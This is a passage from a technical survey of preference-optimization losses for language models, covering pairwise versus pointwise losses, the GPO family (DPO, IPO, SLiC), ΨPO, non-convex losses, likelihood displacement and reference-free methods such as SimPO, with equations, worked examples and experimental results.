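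Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The pairwise step raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so their average doesn't change. The pointwise step raises the chosen score by 0.119 and lowers the rejected one by 0.731, which widens the gap by 0.850 but lowers the average by 0.306. Like the pairwise gradients, the Plackett-Luce gradients in the earlier example add up to zero, apart from rounding, so that step also leaves the average unchanged.

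The pointwise loss widens the gap between this pair by more than the pairwise loss, which widens it by 0.538. The argument is that a model that has to learn the right average score for each prompt has less capacity left for ranking difficult pairs. On this view, the difference in performance between the losses should disappear when a task is so easy that the model can do both, or so hard that it can do neither.

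A toy experiment supports this. Small neural networks learned to rank two numbers for each prompt, and in some runs both numbers were raised by 0.9 for half of the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without this shift, but with it the pointwise losses removed more of the difference between prompts than the pairwise losses did, and ranked less accurately in networks of intermediate size. The difference in accuracy disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units. Scores also varied more between prompts in the Llama 8B models trained with pairwise losses.

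The effect is probably weaker in real training than in the worked example, because the best values of $\beta$ were very small. Suppose training has lowered the log-ratios to −100 for the chosen response and −200 for the rejected one. At the settings that worked best on Llama 8B, the sum of the two gradients is only about 6% of the larger one for APO-Zero, 7% for NCA and 17% for Cal-DPO, compared with 84% in the example. Even a sum this small can add up over a whole run.

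The explanation is also hard to test without an independent measure of difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat summarization as easy and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3B model, which fits the results, but they already knew the results when they did so. A better test would be to check the prediction that the gap on UltraFeedback should close again for a sufficiently large model. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and its gap on mathematics was wider than the 7B model's.

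A pairwise loss also does less to discourage the policy from making the chosen response less likely, a disadvantage that win rates may not reveal. In the Australian example at $\beta = 1$, DPO and IPO give policies A and B the same loss, while all four pointwise losses are lower for A. Fixing the level of each score may reduce ranking accuracy somewhat, but it discourages the policy from lowering the chosen response's likelihood.

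### How far the result extends

Cal-DPO's classification fits in practice, even though its first term is a pairwise logistic loss. At the best setting on Llama 8B, $\beta = 0.0003$, its two squared terms have targets of about +1,667 and −1,667 and gradients in the thousands, while the gradient of the logistic term cannot exceed 1. Still, it would be more accurate to classify losses by whether they fix the level of each score, since a loss can do that and also compare two responses.

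The eight losses include APO-Zero, a close relative of KTO, but not KTO itself. With both weights at 1 and $z_0$ set to zero, KTO's loss on a pair is $1-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$, which is APO-Zero plus a constant. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $z_0$ to zero in some cases, such as after fine-tuning on the same good responses. Their version without $z_0$ beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K, whereas APO-Zero fell behind DPO on chat and mathematics in the later study. The later study is the better guide because its tuning was more extensive, although it did not test KTO's reference point.

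All the data in the eight-loss comparison was paired and collected before training. Every pointwise loss was applied to both a good and a bad response to each prompt, but did not use the pairing. The result therefore supports using a pairwise loss when pairs are available. It does not show how much performance a developer gives up by collecting single labels instead, and the researchers do not extend their conclusions to online training.

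Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments with one response per prompt don't settle the question either. Their labels came from comparisons, so a response labelled "bad" may be a good answer that lost to a better one. Users who rate a single answer judge it on its own, and they probably give more bad ratings on hard prompts. If every recorded answer to a prompt is rated bad, KTO lowers the probability of those answers without any evidence about what should replace them. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the weakness of pointwise losses to differences between prompts, which could matter more in data from single-answer ratings than in the data they used.

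A direct test would use the same model to write all the responses and the same judges to rate each one separately, with three training runs:

- DPO on $n$ prompts with one good and one bad response each.
- KTO on the same $2n$ responses, treated as single examples.
- KTO on $2n$ different prompts with one response each, keeping whatever mixture of good and bad labels results.

The first two runs differ only in the loss, and the second and third differ only in the data. If the third run did better than the second, the wider range of prompts would help more than having two responses to each prompt. Repeating the third run with equal numbers of good and bad labels would show how much of any difference came from the label imbalance.

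## Convex losses: one family containing DPO, IPO and SLiC

DPO, IPO and SLiC all compare a chosen response with a rejected one, and they differ mainly in the loss function they apply to the margin between the two. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang and colleagues group all three in one family, GPO, and study what the choice of loss function changes.

### Preference learning as classification

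A reward model can predict which of two responses a judge will prefer by choosing the one with the higher reward. The share of wrong predictions measures its error but can't guide training, because a tiny change in the rewards usually leaves that share the same. Statisticians instead use a curve $f$ that is high when the preferred response $y_w$ has a lower reward than the other response $y_l$, and falls as the reward of $y_w$ overtakes that of $y_l$. Training then minimizes the average of $f(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

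DPO's substitution works for any such curve. Replace the difference in rewards with the difference in implicit rewards, and the result is a loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

The policy that minimizes this loss is the RLHF solution for whichever reward function minimizes the reward-modelling loss with the same $f$. Many candidates for $f$ come from decades of research on classification. In the table, $z$ stands for $\beta\rho$.

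| Classification loss | $f(z)$ | Preference method | Slope at $z=0$ | Slope at $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | DPO | −0.5 | −0.047 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | SLiC | −1 | 0 |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | IPO | −2 | +4 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | None at the time | −1 | −0.050 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-z)^2$ | None at the time | −2 | 0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | None at the time | −0.25 | −0.004 |

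Two of these entries differ slightly from the original methods. The IPO (identity preference optimization) loss is normally $(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so GPO's $\beta$ is twice IPO's for the same target. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also trains the policy to imitate good responses, which GPO leaves out. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a formula for SLiC that contains no reference model, only the ratio of the policy's two probabilities.

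Tang and colleagues require $f$ to be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases from left to right, and to have a negative slope at zero. Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero, so a negative slope there means that the first step moves the margin in favour of the preferred response. These conditions also mean that, when judges disagree, minimizing the expected loss favours the majority's choice. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response, the expected loss is $p\,f(z)+(1-p)\,f(-z)$, and its slope at zero is $(2p-1)f'(0)$. When $p$ is above one half, this slope is negative, so the minimum of the convex expected loss lies at a positive $z$. The argument is exact for a model that can score each pair independently. Tang and colleagues conjecture that it holds approximately for models that give each response its own reward.

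### When one response always wins

At $z=3$, the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The logistic loss still has a small negative slope there, so DPO keeps pushing the responses apart. The hinge loss is flat, so SLiC stops pushing. The squared loss has a positive slope, so IPO pulls the margin back towards its target.

This matters most when the judge's verdict never varies. The value of $z$ that minimizes each expected loss depends on how often the first response wins:

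| Loss | Wins 75% | Wins 99% | Wins 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 1.10 | 4.60 | No limit |
| Exponential | 0.55 | 2.30 | No limit |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When every verdict favours the same response, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses have no minimum at any finite margin, so the best policy under them gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The other three losses reach their minimum at $z=1$. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stay at that minimum for larger $z$, so they don't push the margin any further. Even $z=1$ can be a large change, since at $\beta=0.1$ it is a margin of 10, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000.

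Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses. The first always beats the other two, and the second always beats the third. The reference policy chooses each a third of the time. At $\beta=1$, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all led to a policy that always gave the first response. The policy that minimizes the squared loss gives the three responses probabilities of 56%, 29% and 15%.

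Tang and colleagues think that losses of the first kind behave reasonably well in practice, because real preferences are almost never unanimous. But a dataset can look unanimous even when people disagree. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets contain only two responses and one label for each prompt. In such data, the winner of every pair won 100% of its recorded comparisons, so widening the margin always lowers DPO's loss on that pair. The main limits on the margin are then the number of training steps and the need for one set of weights to fit every prompt.

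### A penalty on the dataset instead of on the policy

Unlike the RLHF objective, a GPO loss has no separate KL penalty, so any restraint has to come from the curve. For small margins, a Taylor expansion shows where it is:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)] \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

The middle term rewards wider margins, because $f'(0)$ is negative. The last term penalizes the squared margin and is smallest when the policy equals the reference on the recorded responses. Near the start of training, every smooth loss in the family therefore resembles IPO, with $\beta$ multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. The multiplier is 0.5 for the logistic and Savage losses and 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses, so DPO should need about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same balance between reward and penalty. The hinge loss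 is linear near zero, so it has no such penalty.

The KL divergence is closely related to this penalty. If $\rho$ is the margin between two responses sampled from the current policy, then

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\rho^2\big]$$

(The paper prints ½ instead of ¼ because its derivation drops a factor of two.) The KL penalty thus also pushes squared margins towards zero, but on the responses that the policy currently generates. A GPO loss does this on the responses in the dataset, so it can fail to penalize a large change on other responses. Policies A and B in the Australian example have the same margin of 1.099 and so the same squared-margin penalty. If all the other answers count as one response, policy A's KL divergence from the reference is 0.089 and policy B's is 0.364, about four times as large.

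Reducing the dataset penalty does not always reduce the KL divergence, either. Tang and colleagues built a toy example in which the policy is a shifted copy of the reference distribution. The KL divergence is smallest when the shift is zero. The dataset penalty also has a minimum there, but it has others far away, where gradient descent could get stuck.

The penalty and the divergence tracked each other better in a summarization model, at least while it stayed close to the reference. They rose together during training when $\beta$ was large, but when $\beta$ was small, the penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the divergence. Even when they rose together, the divergence was about ten times larger, rising from roughly 0.3 to 30 as the penalty rose from 0.03 to 3. A small increase in the penalty, which the loss controls, can therefore accompany a much larger increase in the divergence,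 which developers care about. The logistic loss was slightly less stable than most of the others in this respect.

### What happened when only the curve changed

Tang and colleagues tested all six losses on summarization, with much the same setup as in their comparison of online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled the data, and they trained smaller T5X policies with each loss, over a range of $\beta$ and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000, the preference model compared the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed policy.

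Overoptimization appeared under every loss. The curves of win rate against KL divergence looked similar, peaking at about the same height and divergence. The curve for the exponential loss peaked slightly higher, but Tang and colleagues caution that the difference may not be statistically significant.

The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. However, the paper also describes 1 as best overall for the logistic loss, so the difference may be smaller than these values suggest. At large values of $\beta$, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the starting policy, the hinge loss came next, and the other three let it move furthest.

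That ordering fits the slopes at large margins better than it fits the Taylor expansion. Under the expansion, the exponential loss should restrain the policy as much as the squared loss, since both have a multiplier of 1. In the experiment, it behaved like the logistic loss. The slopes of the exponential and logistic losses both stay negative no matter how large the margin gets.

In a second experiment, the policies learned from the original human labels, and PaLM 2 compared their summaries with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 2,000 examples. The choice of $\beta$ had a larger effect than the choice of loss. All the losses did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, their best win rates were similar, and direct comparisons between them at $\beta=0.1$ were also close to even.

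By the standard set out at the start, this is good evidence that the shape of the curve predicts little, because nothing else about the algorithm changed and $\beta$ was free to vary. However, it covers only one task and small models of an older design. DPO and IPO also seem to perform similarly on larger models. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of eight losses, described in the previous section, the two were within 1.4 points of each other on all six measures. IPO's apparent resistance to overoptimization in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments also looks less like an advantage, because they compared the losses at equal values of $\beta$, where IPO applies more restraint.

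There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and data is unlimited, the logistic and Savage losses have the same best policy, and the exponential loss has the policy that DPO would reach with twice the $\beta$. Apart from this difference in $\beta$, the three losses can differ only in the path training takes and in the policies they produce from limited data.

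### ΨPO is a different framework

Researchers sometimes confuse GPO with ΨPO (pronounced "psi-PO"), which Azar and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), the paper that also proposed IPO. GPO applies a function to the margin, in a loss averaged over recorded pairs. ΨPO applies a function to the probability of winning, inside an objective that keeps the KL penalty:

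$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that the opposing responses come from, and $\Psi$ is an increasing function of a number between 0 and 1.

DPO corresponds to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win are $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective is the ordinary RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived.

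IPO corresponds to leaving the probability alone, $\Psi(q)=q$, which is where the word "identity" in its name comes from. The reward is then the average win rate $p(y\succ\mu)$, as in the earlier account of offline IPO. From the exact solution of the RLHF problem, the best policy satisfies

$$\rho = \frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}$$

for any two responses, where $\rho$ is the margin of $y$ over $y'$. Nobody knows these win rates, but each recorded verdict gives a noisy estimate. When both responses come from $\mu$, a regression on the target $1/\beta$ if $y$ won and 0 if it lost has the same solution. Each pair appears in both orders, once with the winner first and once with the loser first, so its average contribution is

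$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\rho-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\rho^2\Big] = \Big(\rho-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

with $\rho$ now measured from the winner to the loser. That is the IPO loss. Hu and colleagues note that this shortcut works because of the particular reward that IPO uses and will not generally work for others.

In the ΨPO framework, DPO's objective uses the log-odds of a win. As preferences approach unanimity, these grow without limit, and eventually no fixed KL penalty can outweigh them. IPO's objective uses the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always constrains the policy to some extent.

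Raheja and Pochhi give the name ΨPO to the GPO loss, which applies a convex function to the scaled margin. For DPO, that function is $-\log\sigma(z)$. In the original ΨPO framework, DPO's function is instead the log-odds, which is not convex because it is concave for probabilities below one half and convex only above.

### Whether the curve has to be convex

The Savage loss, which appears in GPO's table, is a counterexample to the paper's title claim about convex functions. A convex curve that slopes downwards at some point must be at least as steep everywhere to the left, so it rises without limit in that direction. The Savage loss always decreases but stays between 0 and 1, levelling off at 1 on the left, so it cannot be convex.

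The Savage loss is convex for $z$ above about −0.69, which includes the start of training. It behaves differently from DPO's logistic loss only on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. At $z=-3$, the slope of the logistic loss is −0.95 and that of the Savage loss is −0.09, so such a pair strongly affects a DPO step but has little effect on a Savage step. Statisticians value the Savage loss because it limits the influence of badly misranked examples, which are sometimes mislabelled.

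In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the Savage loss had much the same trade-off between win rate and divergence as the five convex losses. Convexity therefore seems to matter little in practice, although their runs may have had few pairs in the region where the Savage loss is not convex. A convex $f$ also does not make training a convex problem, because the margin is a complicated function of a neural network's weights.

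Hu and colleagues define a broader family, which requires only that the loss curve be quasi-convex, meaning that it falls throughout, rises throughout, or falls to a minimum and then rises. This includes the Savage loss but excludes losses with several separate minima, which they consider nonsensical. The family also allows another increasing function to replace the logarithm in the margin, so it includes the variants based on other divergences.

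They then prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that any loss in the family that improves the policy where the reference was poor must also worsen it where the reference was already ideal. Hu and colleagues criticize DPO and IPO for this weakness in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to RLHF with a KL penalty, whose optimal policy multiplies the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and so changes even an ideal reference wherever the rewards differ. Neither choosing a different convex loss nor returning to a separate reward model will therefore fix the problem.

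The clearest theoretical result on convexity is in *DPO Unchained* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. They split a preference loss into a choice function, which converts a difference in rewards into a probability of being chosen, and a loss that scores that probability against the actual choice. The scoring loss should be strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability is the true one. DPO uses the sigmoid as its choice function and the log loss as its scoring loss. Zhou and colleagues prove that any strictly decreasing preference loss $f$, convex or not, can be built from any strictly increasing choice function and a suitable strictly proper loss.

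The Savage loss is a simple example. It uses the sigmoid as the choice function and scores its predictions by squared error, which is proper. The loss on a pair is then $(1-\sigma(z))^2 = 1/(1+e^z)^2$. This non-convex loss uses the same Bradley-Terry model as DPO and differs only in how it scores the predictions.

The theory covers choice models in which judges may decline to choose, as well as SimPO's target margin and averaging over tokens. It excludes loss curves that turn upwards, such as IPO's squared loss. Zhou and colleagues warn that such curves can cause problems in classification, while Tang and colleagues treat the upward turn as a stronger form of restraint. Experiments don't give either view much support, since IPO performs about as well as DPO.

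The theorem holds for nearly every decreasing loss curve, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. In a small test with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Zhou and colleagues compared the exponential loss with a non-convex version that levels off at a height of $a$ for badly misranked pairs. Averaged over two runs, the non-convex version won 53.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons at $a=3$, 54.5% at $a=6$ and 44.6% at $a=10$. The results show that a non-convex loss can train a model successfully, but two runs are too few to establish that it is better.

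### How many losses there are

Even with the curve fixed, a designer can change what goes inside it. Richardson and colleagues count the possibilities by translating losses into logic. Each probability in a loss becomes a statement that may be true or false, such as "the policy considers the chosen response valid". DPO contains four, because the policy and the reference model each assign a probability to both responses. A truth table for $n$ statements has $2^n$ rows, and a loss can count each row in favour of the winner, in favour of the loser, for both, or for neither. That gives

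$$4^{2^n}$$

possible structures, or about 4.3 billion for DPO. This is an upper limit, and many of the structures are meaningless or redundant. The shape of $f$ is a further choice on top. In this scheme DPO and IPO have the same logical content and differ only in their curves.

The count of unexplored losses doesn't show how many are worth exploring. Richardson and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with four new losses and compared each with CPO, which resembles DPO without the reference model. The best won 52.0% of comparisons and the other three won between 46.0% and 48.9%. Results varied more between types of prompt than between losses. One loss won 57.9% of comparisons on one subset of the test data and 34.7% on another.

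Language models can also search for losses. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had a language model write loss functions as code. They trained a model with each one and returned the scores, so that the language model could propose others. They named the best result DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic and exponential losses:

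$$f(z) = (1-s)\log(1+e^{-z}) + s\,e^{-z}, \qquad s=\sigma(z/\tau)$$

With the default $\tau=0.05$, the slope at $z=0$ is about +0.78. This breaks GPO's basic condition, because the first step on a pair narrows the margin instead of widening it. At $\beta=0.05$, the curve falls to a dip at a margin of −2.4, rises to a bump at 1.4, and then keeps falling, so it is not even quasi-convex. Lu and colleagues still found that DiscoPOP performed well, including on tasks not used in the search. The bump may be too narrow to do much harm. Margins between responses of several hundred tokens can easily move by more than a few units, so most pairs probably spend little time near it.

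### Why chosen responses can become less likely

Every GPO loss, including DPO and IPO, has the same value for policies A and B in the Australian example, so the whole family permits likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unintentional Unalignment* when training produces it.

Consider a small training step on one pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The step changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

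$$-f'(\beta\rho)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

The first term in the brackets comes from raising the chosen response's probability, and the second comes from lowering the rejected response's. Lowering one affects the other because the model computes both probabilities with the same weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer, the second term is larger, and the chosen response becomes less likely even as the margin grows.

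The loss curve appears only in the factor $-f'(\beta\rho)$, which is positive as long as the loss falls when the margin widens, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction. The analysis therefore covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and the rest of GPO together. The reference model is a constant, so it drops out of the gradients. Razin and colleagues assume a convex loss, but this step needs only a negative slope, so it also applies to the non-convex Savage loss. Over a whole run the curve may still matter somewhat, because a loss that stops widening the margin at a target also stops the displacement.

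Single-token responses show where the lost probability goes. A language model has an output vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches its internal vector for the prompt. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the output vectors lie on a single scale, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it up the scale, towards "Yes":

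| | Before | After a step of size 1 | After a step of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 85% | 53% | 13% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 46% | 86% |
| Odds of "No" against "Never" | 17 | 46 | 126 |

The odds of the chosen token against the rejected one improve with each step, while the model comes to give the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. When the two tokens were dissimilar, the displacement could be just as large but harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer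 "Yes" to "No" reduced "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of that probability went to other spellings of the same word. Results with IPO were similar.

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, multi-token responses, and the fine-tuning stage before DPO. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred in these runs with one prompt and one-token responses, and also in models that had not been fine-tuned first.

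For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that measures how similar a pair looks to the model. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with the signs reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each internal vector freely, and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1.

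The score predicted displacement despite these simplifications. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models on each subset with DPO. For every model, the higher the subset's score, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell. On the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, and neither did comparing only the final internal vectors. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

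Displacement can be harmful in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the two responses when their labels matched. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

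| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop. Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the drop, as did training only on pairs of two harmful answers.

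The experiment is also relevant to Raheja and Pochhi's two explanations for displacement, offline data and an asymmetry in DPO's gradient. The judgements were offline, but the model generated the responses itself before training, so data from other models was not the problem. The most effective remedy kept the DPO loss but trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept.

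Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A loss with this term no longer depends on the margin alone, so it can take different values for policy A and policy B. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, since DPO often improves general chat models, and they leave open whether it affects KTO and ORPO in the same way.

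## Reference models and divergences: what holds the policy in place

Preference data covers only a small part of what a language model can do, so developers want training to change some of a policy's behaviour and leave the rest alone. Surveys put the ways of doing this under "constraint" or "regularization". There are four main kinds:

| Constraint | Examples | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit KL penalty | PPO, GRPO | Penalizes divergence on responses the policy generates |
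| Reference policy inside the loss | DPO, IPO, KTO | Scores recorded responses relative to the reference |
| No reference policy | SimPO, ORPO, CPO | Relies on other terms in the loss, or on short, gentle training |
| Another divergence | f-DPO, χPO | Keeps the reference but changes how the loss measures distance from it |

### The reference policy as a target for each pair

The DPO loss depends on the scaled margin $\beta\rho$, which splits into a part from the policy and a part from the reference:

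$$\beta\rho = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \gamma_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The reference model is frozen, so $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair. DPO compares how strongly the policy favours the chosen response with how strongly the reference does. In the Australian example, the reference favours "Sydney" by two to one, so a policy that gives both cities equal probability has a margin of log 2. Without the reference, its margin would be zero.

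Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) object in *SimPO* that this comparison with the reference model differs from what matters when the policy generates text, which is the probability the policy itself assigns. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO policy's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. They also wanted to avoid running a second model. Dropping the reference model cut run time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, although DPO could save the memory too by running the reference model separately from the policy.

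### Three losses without a reference policy

Write $\bar p(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the policy's probability per token, averaged geometrically over a response of $|y|$ tokens. The three best-known reference-free losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\bar p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\bar p(y_w)}{1-\bar p(y_w)} - \log\frac{\bar p(y_l)}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\Big)$$

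$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\bar p(y_w) - \beta\log\bar p(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) is DPO without the reference, plus a term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen response. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also has an imitation term, but compares the odds of the two responses. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison is close to a reference-free, length-normalized DPO loss when the two responses have similar probabilities. The log-odds change $1/(1-\bar p)$ times as fast as the log-probability, where $\bar p$ is the rejected response's average token probability, so this factor acts as $\beta$. When $\bar p$ is 0.4, the effective $\beta$ is about 1.7.

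SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no imitation term. Like DPO, it gives policies A and B in the Australian example the same loss, because both policies make "Canberra" 1.5 times as likely as "Sydney". The imitation term in CPO and ORPO is 1.02 for policy A and 2.12 for policy B, before weighting.

### SimPO's three changes

SimPO drops the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a target margin $\gamma$. Raheja and Pochhi credit its success to all three changes and recommend it as the default for most practitioners, but they do not separate the effects of the changes.

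Meng and colleagues' ablations cover six of the eight possible combinations. They used two starting models. They fine-tuned Mistral-Base themselves, then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. Mistral-Instruct is an existing assistant, which they trained on pairs of its own responses. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Reference policy | Length normalization | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
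|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (DPO) | No | No | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| No | No | Yes | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| No (SimPO) | Yes | Yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Four comparisons in this table change only the reference policy. With a margin and no length normalization, using a reference raised both models' scores, by 3.3 and 3.9 points. With length normalization and no margin, it raised Mistral-Base's score by 4.2 points and lowered Mistral-Instruct's by 9.2. The standard deviation of each score is a little over one point, so most of these differences are probably real, but removing the reference has no consistent effect across them. The $\beta$ settings may also have suited some combinations better than others.

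The target margin raised SimPO's score by 4.7 and 1.2 points, but it did nothing for DPO on Mistral-Base and lowered DPO's score by 3.8 points on Mistral-Instruct. Zhao and colleagues also found that DPO got steadily worse as they raised the margin. They argue that this is because SimPO's margin is a substitute for the reference policy. DPO subtracts a different $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ for each pair, while SimPO subtracts the same $\gamma$ for all of them, as if an imaginary reference favoured every chosen response by the same amount. If they are right, adding a margin to DPO amounts to adding a second reference.

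### Length normalization as a confounder

Length normalization matters much more when there is no reference model. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and the policy gives each token an average log-probability of −1. Their total log-probabilities are −300 and −200, so a loss that compares totals starts with a margin of −100 on this pair, whatever the quality of the responses. Dividing by length makes the starting margin zero. Subtracting the reference's log-probabilities does too, because they equal the policy's at the start of training.

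The reference only partly does this once training begins. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. In the table above, length normalization without a reference added 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct. With a reference, it added 5.9 points on Mistral-Base but lowered the score by 5.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute that difference to a strong length bias in the UltraFeedback pairs, which the pairs generated by Mistral-Instruct lack.

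A comparison between DPO and SimPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reference policy. It doesn't easily isolate the effect of length normalization either, because dividing by length also shrinks the scores. For responses of 200 tokens, SimPO at $\beta = 2$ weights each token's log-probability as heavily as DPO does at $\beta = 0.01$. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding length normalization to a DPO variant significantly lowered its scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and attributes this to the lower effective $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ might have recovered some of the loss.

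The same problem affects SimPO's last place among Li's 20 losses, where $\beta$ was 0.1 instead of the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. Li's target margin, $\gamma = 0.5$, adds to the problem. SimPO's loss treats a gap of $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability as break-even. At Li's settings the gap is 5, so the chosen response's tokens would have to be, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected one's to break even. At the settings Meng and colleagues used for their four main models, the factor is between 1.1 and 2.2. But Li's SimPO run at seven billion parameters used the same $\beta$ and came first, so bad settings can't fully explain the last place. Li attributes the win largely to the larger SimPO model very reliably following the answer format that the benchmark requires.

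A more recent ablation favours leaving the reference out. *AMoPO* (2025) describes a reference-free, length-normalized method for several objectives at once, and tests it with each feature changed:

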